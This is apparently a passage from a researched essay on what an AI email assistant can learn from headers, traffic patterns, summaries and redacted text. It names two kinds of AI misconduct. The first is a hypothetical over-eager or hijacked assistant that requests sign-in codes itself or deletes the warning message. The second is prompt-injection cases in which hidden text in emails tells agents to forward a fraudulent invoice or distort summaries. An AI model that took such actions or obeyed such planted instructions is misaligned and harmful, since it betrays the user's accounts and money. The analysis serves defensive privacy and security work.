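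If an assistant can read only headers, a sign-in link is about as safe as a code in the body, and both are much safer than a code in the subject line. If the assistant can also open messages, it can use the link or the code, wherever it appears. Of these methods, only a passkey remains out of reach in both cases, though an assistant that controls Joan's browser may find her already signed in.

Users don't get the full benefit of a passkey if the website still accepts older ways to sign in. Bhardwaj and Sastry looked for passkeys on the 100,000 most popular sites and found that major services mostly offer them alongside passwords and older checks. Even if someone normally signs in with a passkey, their account may still accept an emailed recovery code, which an intruder could use instead.

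Some services let users prevent account access through email. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes an optional setting for ChatGPT accounts that requires passkeys or physical security keys and turns off password sign-in. It also disables recovery by email and text message, because somebody who has taken over a user's mailbox or phone number could otherwise use it to get into the account. However, a user who loses every passkey, security key and recovery key can't get help from OpenAI's support staff. Many people would reasonably not accept that risk for a shopping account, and perhaps not even for a payroll account.

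### Whether a short lifetime is enough

Defenders of metadata-only access can point out that a code in a subject line expires within minutes. Tavares reports limits of 5 minutes for Gravatar and 15 for Docker. Joan's archive may contain hundreds of old codes, but none of them would let anybody in. Expiry therefore protects well against a misaligned agent that searches years of headers, or a thief who steals a stored copy of them.

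Code expiry gives less protection against an agent that keeps checking for new mail. Suppose a code remains valid for L minutes, nobody uses it, and the agent checks the mailbox every T minutes. If the code arrives at a random point between two checks, the chance that the agent sees it before it expires is L/T, or certainty if L is at least as large as T. An agent that checks once an hour has a one-in-six chance of seeing a 10-minute code in time. The chance rises to two in three if it checks every 15 minutes, and to certainty if it checks at least every 10 minutes.

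The single-use rule improves these odds when Joan has requested the code herself. If she takes about 34 seconds to use the code, like the median participant in the 2020 study, an agent that checks every 15 minutes has at most about a 4% chance of seeing it before she uses it. But an assistant that receives each message as it arrives could see every code within seconds, and may enter one faster than Joan can.

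The calculation also assumes that codes arrive at random times, but in the cases that matter most, someone chooses when the code is sent. An intruder who has Joan's password can make the payroll site send a code by trying to sign in while her hijacked assistant is running. An over-eager assistant requests the code itself and waits for it. In both cases, Joan didn't request the code and isn't trying to use it, so whoever reads the subject line first can use the code until it expires.

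An assistant that can only read metadata can't delete the message containing an unexpected code, so Joan may notice it and realise that somebody is trying to get into her account. She would have to notice within a few minutes to prevent the sign-in, though noticing later could still limit the damage. If the assistant can also modify her mail, as Google's usual setup for agents allows, it could remove the message before she sees it.

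## What contact records and encrypted traffic reveal

Even without the subject lines, Joan's assistant would still see who had written to her and when. Studies of telephone records show that this information can be enough to reveal an illness or a relationship, although researchers have checked only a few such inferences. Someone watching encrypted internet traffic sees even less, only the size, timing and direction of the data, but can sometimes work out what a person is discussing with an AI model.

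### What telephone records gave away

Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell of Stanford University wrote *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016) to bring evidence to the political argument over the US National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records. Officials had defended the programme partly on the grounds that it did not record what people said. The researchers asked volunteers to install an Android app that sent in their call and text logs, which gave the number, time, direction and length of each call or text but not its content. Akpan reports in *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* (2016) that 823 adults supplied records of 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts over eight months.

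The researchers first had to find out who owned the phone numbers. Using free sources such as Facebook and Yelp, they identified 32% of 30,000 randomly chosen numbers. With a $19.95 public records service and 70 minutes of Google searches, they identified 82%. The second figure presumably comes from a smaller sample, since nobody could look up thousands of numbers by hand in 70 minutes. Email makes this step largely unnecessary, because a header usually includes the sender's name and an organisation's address often ends in its own domain.

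The researchers also identified participants' romantic partners with 80% accuracy from call volume and 76% accuracy from the number of daily texts, checking their answers against Facebook relationship statuses.

*MetaPhone: The Sensitivity of Telephone Metadata* (Mutchler, 2014) gives more detail on sensitive contacts, using data from an earlier stage of the project, which had 546 participants. The table shows some of the results beside the closest match in Joan's inbox.

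| Kind of organisation | Participants with at least one call | Similar sender in Joan's inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Health services | 57% | Marlow Street Oncology Clinic |
| Oncology | 1% | Marlow Street Oncology Clinic |
| Financial services | 40% | Fenland Bank |
| Legal services | 10% | Pell & Drummond, Employment Solicitors |
| Recruiting and job placement | 10% | Castle Recruitment |
| Religious organisations | 8% | None |

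Few people have a reason to call an oncology practice, so a call to one reveals much more than a call to a bank. A bank call reveals very little, since 40% of participants had contact with a financial company.

The researchers could check one kind of inference, about religion, against participants' Facebook profiles. Fifteen people had listed a clear religious status, including atheism, and had also had phone contact with a religious organisation. The researchers guessed that each person belonged to the religion whose organisations they called most, and were right for 11 of the 15, or 73%. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 90%.

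Combinations of calls revealed more than single calls did. One participant spoke at length with cardiologists, had shorter calls with a laboratory and a pharmacy, and called a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another called a shop specialising in a type of semiautomatic rifle and the customer service line of a company that makes them. The researchers confirmed the heart condition and the gun ownership from public sources. Calls by three other people suggested multiple sclerosis, growing marijuana and a visit to a family planning clinic. The researchers chose not to ask them whether this was right because the subjects were so sensitive.

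That restraint was decent, but it means the study confirmed only two of its five main examples. The researchers also chose those examples because they were striking, and didn't count how many equally suggestive patterns would have misled them. The participants were volunteers with Android phones, so the percentages in the table may not apply to the wider public. The study shows convincingly that contact records can reveal an illness, but not how often such guesses are right. Roughly six months of records were enough to reveal one, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016).

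Personality traits are much harder to infer. *Computational privacy*, a work on the uses of metadata, reports that data on how and when people call or text can predict these traits up to 1.7 times better than random guessing. Leakage measures how much a view of the data improves an observer's best guess at a secret, and here it is at most log₂ 1.7, or about 0.77 bits. By comparison, showing an observer a six-digit code in a subject line leaks about 20 bits, because it raises the chance of a correct guess from one in a million to certainty.

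Contact records also expose people who never agreed to share anything. The Stanford researchers estimated that the agency could reach about 25,000 people from one suspect by collecting the records of everyone the suspect had called and everyone those people had called. Joan's assistant can't follow such a chain because it reads only one mailbox, but it still sees who writes to her. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) gives the example of a journalist whose contact with somebody inside a government department may be enough to expose the source. If Joan had emailed a reporter about the planned redundancies, the reporter's address alone would be enough to get her into trouble.

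### Joan's inbox without the subject lines

Without the Subject column, the assistant gets eight senders and a time for each. Joan uses one mailbox for work and private matters, so most of these contacts have at least two reasonable explanations.

| Time | Sender | What an observer might infer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:02 | Northway Payroll | Joan has just tried to sign in | A routine payslip notice |
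| 08:30 | Marlow Street Oncology Clinic | Joan is a cancer patient | A relative is the patient, or the clinic bought furniture |
| 09:14 | Pell & Drummond, Employment Solicitors | Joan is in dispute with her employer | The firm advises the company and has sent an invoice |
| 10:41 | Castle Recruitment | Joan is looking for a job | The recruiter writes to everybody |
| 11:05 | Fenland Bank | Joan banks there | An advertisement |
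| 12:20 | Human Resources | Something is happening to Joan's job | A message to all staff |
| 13:37 | Owen Tait | Joan works with him | He is a friend or a customer |
| 16:00 | The Rye Letter | Joan likes baking | A newsletter about the town of Rye |

Received email is weaker evidence than a phone call in one respect, because anyone can send Joan an email, whereas participants in the Stanford study chose to make many of their calls. An observer would learn more from messages she sent, which a metadata permission usually covers too. A reply to Pell & Drummond, for example, would show that she had taken an interest in them.

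Other headers help distinguish between the explanations. The To and Cc fields may show whether Human Resources wrote to Joan alone or to the whole company. Other fields could show that the solicitors' message was part of a conversation, even without the "Re:" in its subject line.

The combination is more informative than any single line. In the Stanford data, 10% of participants had called a legal service and 10% a recruiter. If the two were unrelated, about 1% would have contacted both, and that is over months rather than one morning. Joan's pattern is therefore unusual enough to notice, but that doesn't make it likely that she is leaving. People in accounts deal with all kinds of suppliers, and both firms could be suppliers.

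The timing of messages is more useful to an observer than anything else in the mailbox. One message from an oncology clinic could be about an invoice or somebody else's appointment. But if the clinic wrote every three weeks for half a year, and a pharmacy wrote a day or two after each message, the pattern would be hard to explain unless Joan or someone close to her was having treatment.

So the assistant can be nearly certain that Joan has had contact with a cancer clinic, reasonably confident after several months that she or a relative is ill, and much less sure that she is about to lose her job. Even a weak inference can do damage. If her manager heard that she was talking to employment solicitors, it might hurt her even if they had only been chasing a payment.

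File names allow similar inferences. *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (2016) examines apps that users connect to their cloud storage and compares what the files' metadata and contents each reveal. The researchers' software found general topics in the metadata, and 78% of them matched one of the user's top five interests. But only 31% of the narrower concepts it found in the metadata also appeared in the contents, though many of the others were close in meaning. Joan's file names would probably reveal that she works on payroll and redundancies, but would not reliably reveal who is losing their job.

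### Removing the names

Research on location records suggests that a developer who stores Joan's headers without her name, or rounds the times, may not hide her well. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), De Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone location data for 1.5 million people. The data recorded each person's location to the nearest hour and phone antenna. Four known combinations of place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people.

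The researchers then made the data coarser and found that uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution. By that formula, making the data ten times coarser would still leave uniqueness at about 79% of its former level (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79). Halving uniqueness would require data about a thousand times coarser, which would be useless for most purposes.

In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) found that four points singled out 98% of people in three months of records from a million people. Three points singled out 93%, and two points 69%. Using a statistical model, they estimated that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. They were testing critics' objection that people stood out only because earlier datasets were small. One critic had estimated that four points would single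 out only 1% of about 20 million people.

That last figure depends on the model's assumptions, for instance that a sample of a million is representative of a whole country. The researchers also calculated a lower bound with fewer assumptions, which was 22% for four points and 87% for five. Even 22% is far above the critic's 1%, so the objection fails, though the true figure for a country could be well below 93%.

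A unique record identifies a person only to someone who already knows four places and times for that person. A colleague of Joan's could easily know something equivalent, such as when Human Resources wrote to her and when Owen Tait shared a file. Farzanehfar and colleagues expect uniqueness to fall slowly as other detailed datasets grow too, but their percentages can't be assumed to hold for email headers. The problem concerns stored or shared copies, since the mailbox Joan's own assistant reads is already identified as hers.

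### From dialled numbers to location histories

Courts have become more willing to accept that metadata can reveal private facts. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the police didn't need a warrant to record the numbers a suspect dialled from home, because callers knowingly give those numbers to the phone company.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for six months to two years. The directive excluded content, but the court reasoned that the records, taken together, could allow very precise conclusions about people's private lives.

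In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police carry out a search when they obtain a person's location records from a phone network. In June 2026, the Court extended this to the location history that Google keeps for its users in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). According to the official summary of that decision, the Court rejected the government's argument that a short stretch of location data shouldn't count as a search. Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*, notes that the vote was 6–3 and that police can still obtain such data with a valid warrant.

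In *Carpenter* the Court called location records "qualitatively different" from telephone numbers and bank records, and it repeated the distinction in *Chatrie*. American law therefore doesn't reflect the main lesson of the Stanford study, which used only telephone records. But the *Chatrie* summary also compares location history to emails, documents and calendars, as things users reasonably regard as their own even when stored on Google's servers.

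These rulings limit governments, so they don't restrict an assistant that Joan has connected herself. They are relevant because the judges had to assess much the same argument as the one for metadata-only access. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) calls the distinction between content and metadata "largely passé" as a guide to how sensitive the data are. It notes that people disagree about whether an email's subject is content or metadata, and that metadata is easier to analyse than content and cheaper to store.

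*Machine Learning Against Terrorism* likewise finds the "appeal to metadata" at least partly flawed, in part because machine learning is good at recognising patterns. The Stanford researchers had to search for some organisations by hand to learn what they did, but a language model can recognise an oncology clinic, for example, without a search.

### A view from the network

An observer on the network sees less than an agent that holds the headers. The observer might be Joan's internet provider, the staff who run her employer's network, or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi. They can watch data pass between her device and the company that runs her AI assistant, but encryption hides the contents, including every sender's name. Studies of this kind of traffic analysis show how much an observer can infer from patterns in encrypted traffic, but they don't measure what Joan's assistant could learn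 from her headers.

Standard web encryption hides the content of a message but not its length, because the encrypted version is usually as long as the original plus a small fixed amount. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many services send each token as soon as the model produces it. Someone watching the connection sees a series of small packets and can work out the length of each token from the size of its packet.

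Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed that token lengths could be enough to recover text. Many sentences can fit the same list of word lengths. The researchers point out that even a short sentence with two unknown nouns, one of four letters and one of five, has nearly 800,000 grammatical solutions. But AI assistants write predictably, and each sentence gives clues about the next. By training a language model to guess text from token lengths, the researchers accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%.

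The results applied to English text from services that did not add padding, or extra data, to disguise the length of each token. In early 2024 these services included ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. The researchers did not find the weakness in Google's Bard. The method recovered the assistant's side of the conversation, which often repeats the user's question or makes it obvious. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, responded by adding text of random length to each token it sends.

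Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) pursued a narrower goal in *Whisper Leak* and achieved it more reliably. They tried to tell whether a conversation was about one topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it with the help of a language model, sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets.

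The study's main score measures how well a classifier finds the target conversations without flagging others. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would score about 50% on this data. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's models. Packet sizes alone were usually enough for a good result. The way a company delivers the text also seems to matter, since the score for GPT-4o mini was 98.6% when OpenAI ran it and 93.4% when Microsoft did.

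The researchers tested one topic with single questions sent from computers in data centres, and providers have since replaced many of the models. Real traffic is messier, which would make the topic harder to identify. But longer conversations would give an observer more data, and the classifiers kept improving with more training data for the one model on which the researchers tried this. After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random-length text to their streamed responses, as Cloudflare had done.

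### How false alarms multiply

A high score on test data can overstate how well an observer would do in practice. Nearly half the conversations that McDonald and Bar Or collected were about money laundering, while on a real network almost none would be. So they also estimated how the classifiers would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every sensitive one.

Two measures are needed here. Recall is the share of sensitive conversations that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are sensitive. If R is the recall, F the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier flags by mistake, and k the number of unrelated conversations for each sensitive one, then

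precision = R / (R + kF).

For GPT-4o on Microsoft's service, the researchers estimated a precision of 1.1% at a recall of 5%. The formula then gives an F of about 0.045%, a low rate of one mistake in roughly 2,200 unrelated conversations. The table shows how this classifier performs when it looks for 100 sensitive conversations in increasingly large sets of conversations.

| Unrelated conversations | Sensitive ones found | Unrelated ones flagged | Precision |
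|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.045 on average | 99% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 4.5 on average | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 450 | 1.1% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows. In the last row, an observer who acted on every flag would correctly identify 5 of the 100 people, miss the other 95, and wrongly suspect 450 others.

The researchers report much more alarming figures for 17 other models, with an estimated precision of 100% at recalls of 5% to 20%. The classifiers flagged no unrelated conversations at those settings, but the test included at most 11,716 of them. By a common rule of thumb, finding no errors in n attempts is compatible with a true error rate as high as 3/n, which here is about one in 3,900. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic, that error rate would cut precision to between 2% and 7%. The true precision might well be close to 100%, but the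 test is too small to establish that. McDonald and Bar Or say these figures are extrapolations and should be interpreted conservatively, though they think the similar results across so many models point to a real risk.

An observer can improve precision by waiting for a second conversation. Suppose everyone has two conversations on their usual topic, and the observer acts only if the classifier flags both. If the classifier's mistakes were independent, false alarms would fall from 450 to about 0.2 and expected correct identifications from 5 to 0.25, raising precision from 1.1% to about 55%. The mistakes are probably related, because somebody who often asks about banking rules may trigger the classifier every time, so the gain would be smaller.

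The same arithmetic applies to headers. If an employer searched the headers of 10,000 staff for people about to leave, most of those with both a solicitor and a recruiter in their mail might have an ordinary reason. Joan's assistant looks at only one person, but it would still overestimate the chance of a departure if it ignored how rarely this pattern means that somebody is leaving.

### When the assistant uses tools

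Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they do more than send text. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded the encrypted traffic between users and agents built for particular jobs, such as searching the scientific literature or drawing diagrams. An agent that creates an image typically sends a short description, pauses, then sends a large burst of data. A web search produces one burst for finding pages and another for summarising them.

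The researchers' classifier, AgentPrint, used such patterns to identify an agent's type of task with 94.1% accuracy. It also identified which of 50 agents a person was using, with an F1 score of 0.866 (a measure combining precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). It had been trained on all 50. When the researchers added unfamiliar agents, the typical score stayed above 0.80.

The agents a person uses can reveal things about them. Someone who regularly uses an agent for diagnosing diseases may be a doctor, or may be ill. The researchers tried to guess people's occupations from the agents they used. They sorted occupations into 12 broad groups and let the system name three for each person. Three groups picked at random would include the right one 25% of the time.

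For 3,306 simulated users in occupations where AI is particularly useful, the correct group was among the three guesses 73.9% of the time. This fell to 58.9% for simulated users from all 923 listed occupations. In a test with 49 real people, it was 69.1%, but with a group that small, the figure could easily be off by 13 percentage points in either direction. That test also seems to have relied on the participants' preferences among agents rather than on traffic intercepted from their computers. The results are well above chance, but an observer who has narrowed Joan's work to three broad groups still doesn't know that she works in accounts.

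Most of those users were simulated from descriptions of what people in each occupation do, and real people are less consistent. Joan might use a coding agent to fix a spreadsheet and a recipe agent at lunch. Still, accuracy rose as the system observed more of the agents a person used, and an employer who monitored the same computer for months would observe more of them too. Joan's employer might then be able to tell that she was using an agent for legal questions without reading the questions.

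### What padding and batching cost

Service providers can disguise these patterns in several ways, each of which uses more data or slows the response. Besides padding, they can use batching, sending several tokens together to hide their individual lengths and leave fewer packets to measure. They can also inject fake packets between the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three methods with GPT-4o mini.

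| Measure | Classifier's score before | Classifier's score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data with each piece of text |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Usually two to three times as much traffic |

Users would hardly notice small batches. If a model produces 50 tokens a second, a batch of five takes a tenth of a second to fill. In the researchers' tests, two of Google's older models sent batches of about 55 tokens, which would take just over a second at that speed. Google probably chose large batches for efficiency rather than privacy, but these models were among the harder ones to classify (81.9% and 83.5%). Batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but GPT-4o mini benefited unusually little from batching.

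Even a drop of four or five points from one of these measures may matter a good deal when the topic is rare. GPT-4o mini scored about five points lower on Microsoft's service than on OpenAI's. With 10,000 other conversations for every one on the topic, and a recall of 10%, the researchers estimated a precision of 2.3% for Microsoft's version and 100% for OpenAI's. Both estimates are based on only a handful of errors or none, so the contrast is less exact than it looks. The researchers judge that random padding probably brings the risk below a practical level for now, but warn that better classifiers could change this.

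A service can provide stronger protection by making every packet the same size and sending packets at a constant rate, even when it has no text to send. The pattern then reveals almost nothing beyond how long the connection lasted. But the service has to send filler when the model has no text ready, and hold text back when the model produces it faster than the fixed rate. Few companies would accept that for every conversation, though it might suit a service that gives medical or legal advice.

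Padding each token would probably protect agents less than chatbots. Random text hides the length of a word, but not a ten-second pause while a tool runs or the arrival of a large image. To hide those, a provider would have to fill the pauses with fake traffic and pad small results to the size of large ones, so the extra traffic would grow with the number and variety of tools the agent uses.

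## What summaries and redacted text let through

An assistant that sees only headers can't tell Joan what a sender is asking her to do. Some systems therefore let one component, the reader, open the full text and pass a reduced version to the agent that can use tools. The reduced version may be a summary, a redacted copy or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning). Summaries and redacted copies often reveal what the user wanted to hide, and researchers have repeatedly reconstructed text from embeddings. Passing only labels from a short, fixed list of categories reveals far less, but the agent can also do much less with them.

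Splitting the work this way limits the harm a hostile message can do. The reader needs no browser and no permission to send mail, so a message that hijacks it can only distort what it passes on. But the reader is usually a language model, and what it leaves out can vary from message to message, whereas a metadata permission always withholds the body.

### One message in five forms

The first row of this table shows a possible body for the solicitors' reply in line 3. The other rows show what an agent might receive instead.

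| Form | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Full text | Dear Joan, thank you for your call. If Human Resources offers you £14,500 on Friday, please don't sign anything there. You have worked in accounts for eleven years and your treatment at Marlow Street runs until March, so you may have grounds to ask for more. Ruth Pell |
| Summary | A solicitor advises Joan not to sign a settlement on Friday and thinks her medical treatment may entitle her to more. |
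| Redacted copy | Dear NAME, thank you for your call. If Human Resources offers you AMOUNT on DATE, please don't sign anything there. You have worked in accounts for eleven years and your treatment at PLACE runs until DATE, so you may have grounds to ask for more. NAME |
| Embedding | 1,536 numbers, beginning 0.021, −0.008, 0.047 |
| Fixed categories | Type: legal. Needs a reply: no. Urgency: this week. |

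The summary omits the amount of money but includes the two facts Joan would most want to keep private, her illness and the threat to her job. The redacted copy hides every name and amount but still reveals both facts.

Redaction tools mostly serve hospitals, courts and researchers, who publish records about many people and need to hide which record belongs to whom. Joan's assistant reads mail already identified as hers, so removing her name helps only if the text later reaches somebody who can't work out who she is.

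A summary or redacted message may repeat the secret, or omit it but leave enough to infer it. Text in the message may also steer the reader into writing what an outsider wants.

### Private details that survive a summary

*How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* (Hughes, Ma and Aletras, 2024) tested six models on summarizing hospital records and refugee cases. The published documents contain no personal details, so the researchers inserted invented ones and checked whether they reappeared in the summaries. Two doctors also summarized 74 of the hospital records, aiming to leave out personal details. The doctors let through 4% of the references to a patient's gender, compared with 8% for GPT-4o, 16% for DeepSeek-Chat and 26% for Llama 3.3, mostly in words like "he" and "she".

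The best set-ups did much better than these figures suggest. People checked the two most private set-ups' summaries of 100 documents and found personal details from the source in only five cases, all from a Llama model that the researchers had trained for the task. But models can also fail in odd ways. In one refugee case, DeepSeek-Chat added a list of the personal details it had removed, including the person's age and first name. These models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

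*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) later tested a local copy of Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, which Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude. A small model first writes a short description of each conversation, with instructions to leave out anything that identifies the user. The system then groups similar descriptions, and a larger model writes a title and two sentences about each group. The test used small models from four families and 100 invented medical conversations. The table shows how often each detail still appeared in the small models' descriptions.

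| Detail | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 44% | 2% | 35% | 22% |
| Gender | 63% | 53% | 57% | 53% |
| Symptoms | 92% | 42% | 51% | 27% |
| Disease | 73% | 39% | 51% | 49% |

A disease doesn't identify anyone by itself, so a model that kept it may have correctly followed its instructions to remove identifying details. That makes the result more worrying for Joan, because the secret in her mailbox is her illness, which such instructions don't tell the model to remove.

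The risk also grows with each message. If a summary reveals a disease with probability p, and the reader summarises n messages about it, at least one summary reveals it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the clinic writes to Joan every three weeks for half a year, or about nine times. At Gemma's rate of 39%, the lowest in the table, the chance is about 99%. The formula assumes that the summaries are independent, but a model that leaves the disease out once will probably tend to do so again, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.

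Summarizing affects codes and passwords differently from illnesses. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random strings in 500 chat histories and introduced each string as a private session token. An agent stored the user's side of each history as full text, key facts or a one-sentence summary. The researchers then asked the agent for the strings directly, indirectly and with a trick instruction.

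| What the agent stored | Strings recovered, Gemma 3 12B | Strings recovered, GPT-4o-mini | Questions about the user answered correctly, Gemma 3 12B | Questions about the user answered correctly, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 73% | 70% | 57% | 59% |
| Key facts | 29% | 28% | 52% | 54% |
| One-sentence summaries | 27% | 2% | 50% | 52% |

Summaries removed most of the strings and lowered the rate of correct answers by only five to seven percentage points, which is a good tradeoff. But a random string is easy to drop from a summary of a long conversation because it is unrelated to the rest. A sign-in code is harder to drop because it is the reason the message was sent. A summary of the payroll email in line 1 would be of little use to Joan without the code, so a helpful model would probably include it.

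A summary can also expose a secret after the original text is deleted. In a smaller test with 50 histories, Chen and colleagues deleted a string from the stored text and could still recover it from the summary in about 20% of cases, roughly the same rate as when nothing was deleted. Deleting or rewriting the summary as well eliminated the problem. Joan could delete the solicitors' email and reasonably believe it was gone while her assistant still stored a sentence about it.

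### Secrets that a reader can still work out

Removing names and numbers from a record leaves the story, which often reveals the rest. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues measured how much a stranger could learn from sanitised records, using patient descriptions from medical exam questions. The stranger knows three facts about a person, worded differently from the record, and searches the sanitised collection for the best match. The researchers scored how much of the person's original record the match revealed. They measured how useful the sanitised versions remained by how often a model could still answer the exam questions.

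| Treatment of the record | Information still available | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal information | 74% | 67% |
| A model removes identifying details, then paraphrases | 67% | 67% |
| A model repeatedly guesses personal traits and removes the clues | 47% | 62% |
| Software finds personal disclosures and makes them vaguer | 45% | 62% |
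| Whole record removed | Not scored | 44% |

In the study, a search recovered 85% of the information from untouched records and 74% after commercial redaction, so the tool removed only 11 percentage points. As designed, it removed details like names and addresses, but it left the medical history and social background. The searcher found the right person's record 92% of the time before redaction and 79% after.

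Stronger treatments removed about half the available information with a modest loss of usefulness. The researchers also generated new records under a formal limit on what each original could reveal. These records kept only 8% to 10% of the information, but the exam score fell to about 42%, lower than when the model had no record at all.

A stranger who knows nothing else about a person can now often identify them from a redacted summary by searching the web. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with only this summary and web search correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost between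 one and four dollars.

People who publish a link to their real name have made little effort to hide, and the researchers say their profiles are much easier to identify than most anonymous accounts. A harder test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agent suggested names for 11 of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of those names correct, but they had to check the matches by hand and couldn't be certain.

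In a larger experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles, allowing only one wrong match in a hundred. An older statistical method identified 0.1% of the users. Comparing embeddings of model-written profiles identified 4.4%, and adding a model that reasoned about the most likely candidates raised that to 45.1%. Much of the danger therefore comes from combining clues, which redaction software doesn't do when it checks one phrase at a time.

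Joan's assistant doesn't need to identify her, but it may pass on what she wrote. If it asked a public forum what someone with eleven years in a furniture maker's accounts department should do about a settlement during cancer treatment, her colleagues would recognise her immediately.

A model's replies can leak a secret number even when the model refuses to state it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number with instructions to protect it, then asked for harmless, unrelated text. A second model, trained on the first one's behavior, tried to recover the number from the replies. It recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6. These were the best results across many set-ups. For secrets of four or more digits,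 recovery from two of the eight models never beat chance.

The likely cause is that a model told to protect a value avoids it, which leaves a gap in its other output. Longer, more explicit instructions to keep the secret made Claude Opus 4.6 leak more. The experiment didn't involve summaries, and an observer who wanted a sign-in code would have to collect enough replies before it expired. Still, the result is a good reason to have ordinary software remove a code before the reader sees the message, so that keeping the code secret doesn't depend on a model.

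Fairoze and colleagues also tried to infer facts such as health conditions and financial events from routine replies. Their method found 64% of the true facts but wrongly reported about 32% of the false ones as true. When they tuned it to a false alarm rate of 2.4%, it found 14% of the true facts. For now, the sender's address would reveal more about Joan's illness than this method would.

### Messages that steer the summariser

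A reader that opens message bodies takes in all the text that a metadata permission would have kept out, including text that people can't see. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists a company report from 26 October 2026 on an invoice fraud aimed at email agents, and Trent (2026) describes the case in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*. On 22 October, Sublime observed emails that appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of the target's own company and contained false invoices for about $88,000. Most went to financial controllers, and an expiring discount put pressure on them to pay.

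The emails also contained an instruction, invisible to people but readable by software, for any AI agent to forward the message and its attachment unchanged to an address at the target's company. The attackers apparently hoped that the accounts department would then treat the invoice as genuine. The fraud could therefore work by persuading the controller or by hijacking the controller's assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has also found emails aimed at both people and AI assistants.

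When Sublime tested the message on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the trick and recommended reporting the email. Trent reports no case in which an agent forwarded the invoice. Still, the attack shows that criminals now think email agents are common enough to be worth targeting.

If the reader model has no tools, it can't forward anything, so an instruction hidden in an email has to reach the agent through the summary. If the summary includes the hidden text, the agent receives the instruction from a component it has more reason to trust than a stranger's email. Separating the reader model from the agent therefore stops the attack only if the summary omits the instruction or the agent ignores it.

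A hijacked reader could also write a false summary, and an agent that never sees the original can't notice the error. In a laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint, an instruction hidden in an email as invisible text hijacked the model summarising it. Forcepoint tested one message on one model, with ten trials for the altered email and ten for a clean one, so the result shows only that a summariser can be vulnerable. If a hijacked reader gave somebody in accounts a wrong amount or due date, the mistake might be more expensive than a leaked secret.

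The risk is greater when one summary covers several messages, because a hostile message can influence what the reader writes about the others. Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their copy of Clio. They planted conversations designed to be grouped with a target's and to make the system name the target's disease. Knowing the target's age, gender and one symptom, they identified the disease in 34% of cases with Claude models and 71% with Qwen models, compared with 22% by guessing from those facts alone. A final check by another model for private details in the summaries was unreliable.

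The researchers succeeded less often as the system analysed more conversations, because the ones they planted joined the right group less often. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, they could extract the disease of only 2% of targets, even when they knew five symptoms, though every disease they named was correct. Anthropic has reported that outside testers couldn't identify any users of the real system. The researchers reply that those tests didn't consider outsiders who plant conversations.

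A mailbox usually holds too few messages for a combined summary to hide what any one of them says. If Joan's assistant writes one daily digest of her eight messages, it summarises an email from anybody who writes that morning together with those from her solicitors. A developer can avoid this by having the model that reads the messages summarise each one separately, with no memory of the others. A hostile message could then distort its own summary but couldn't expose anything about the others.

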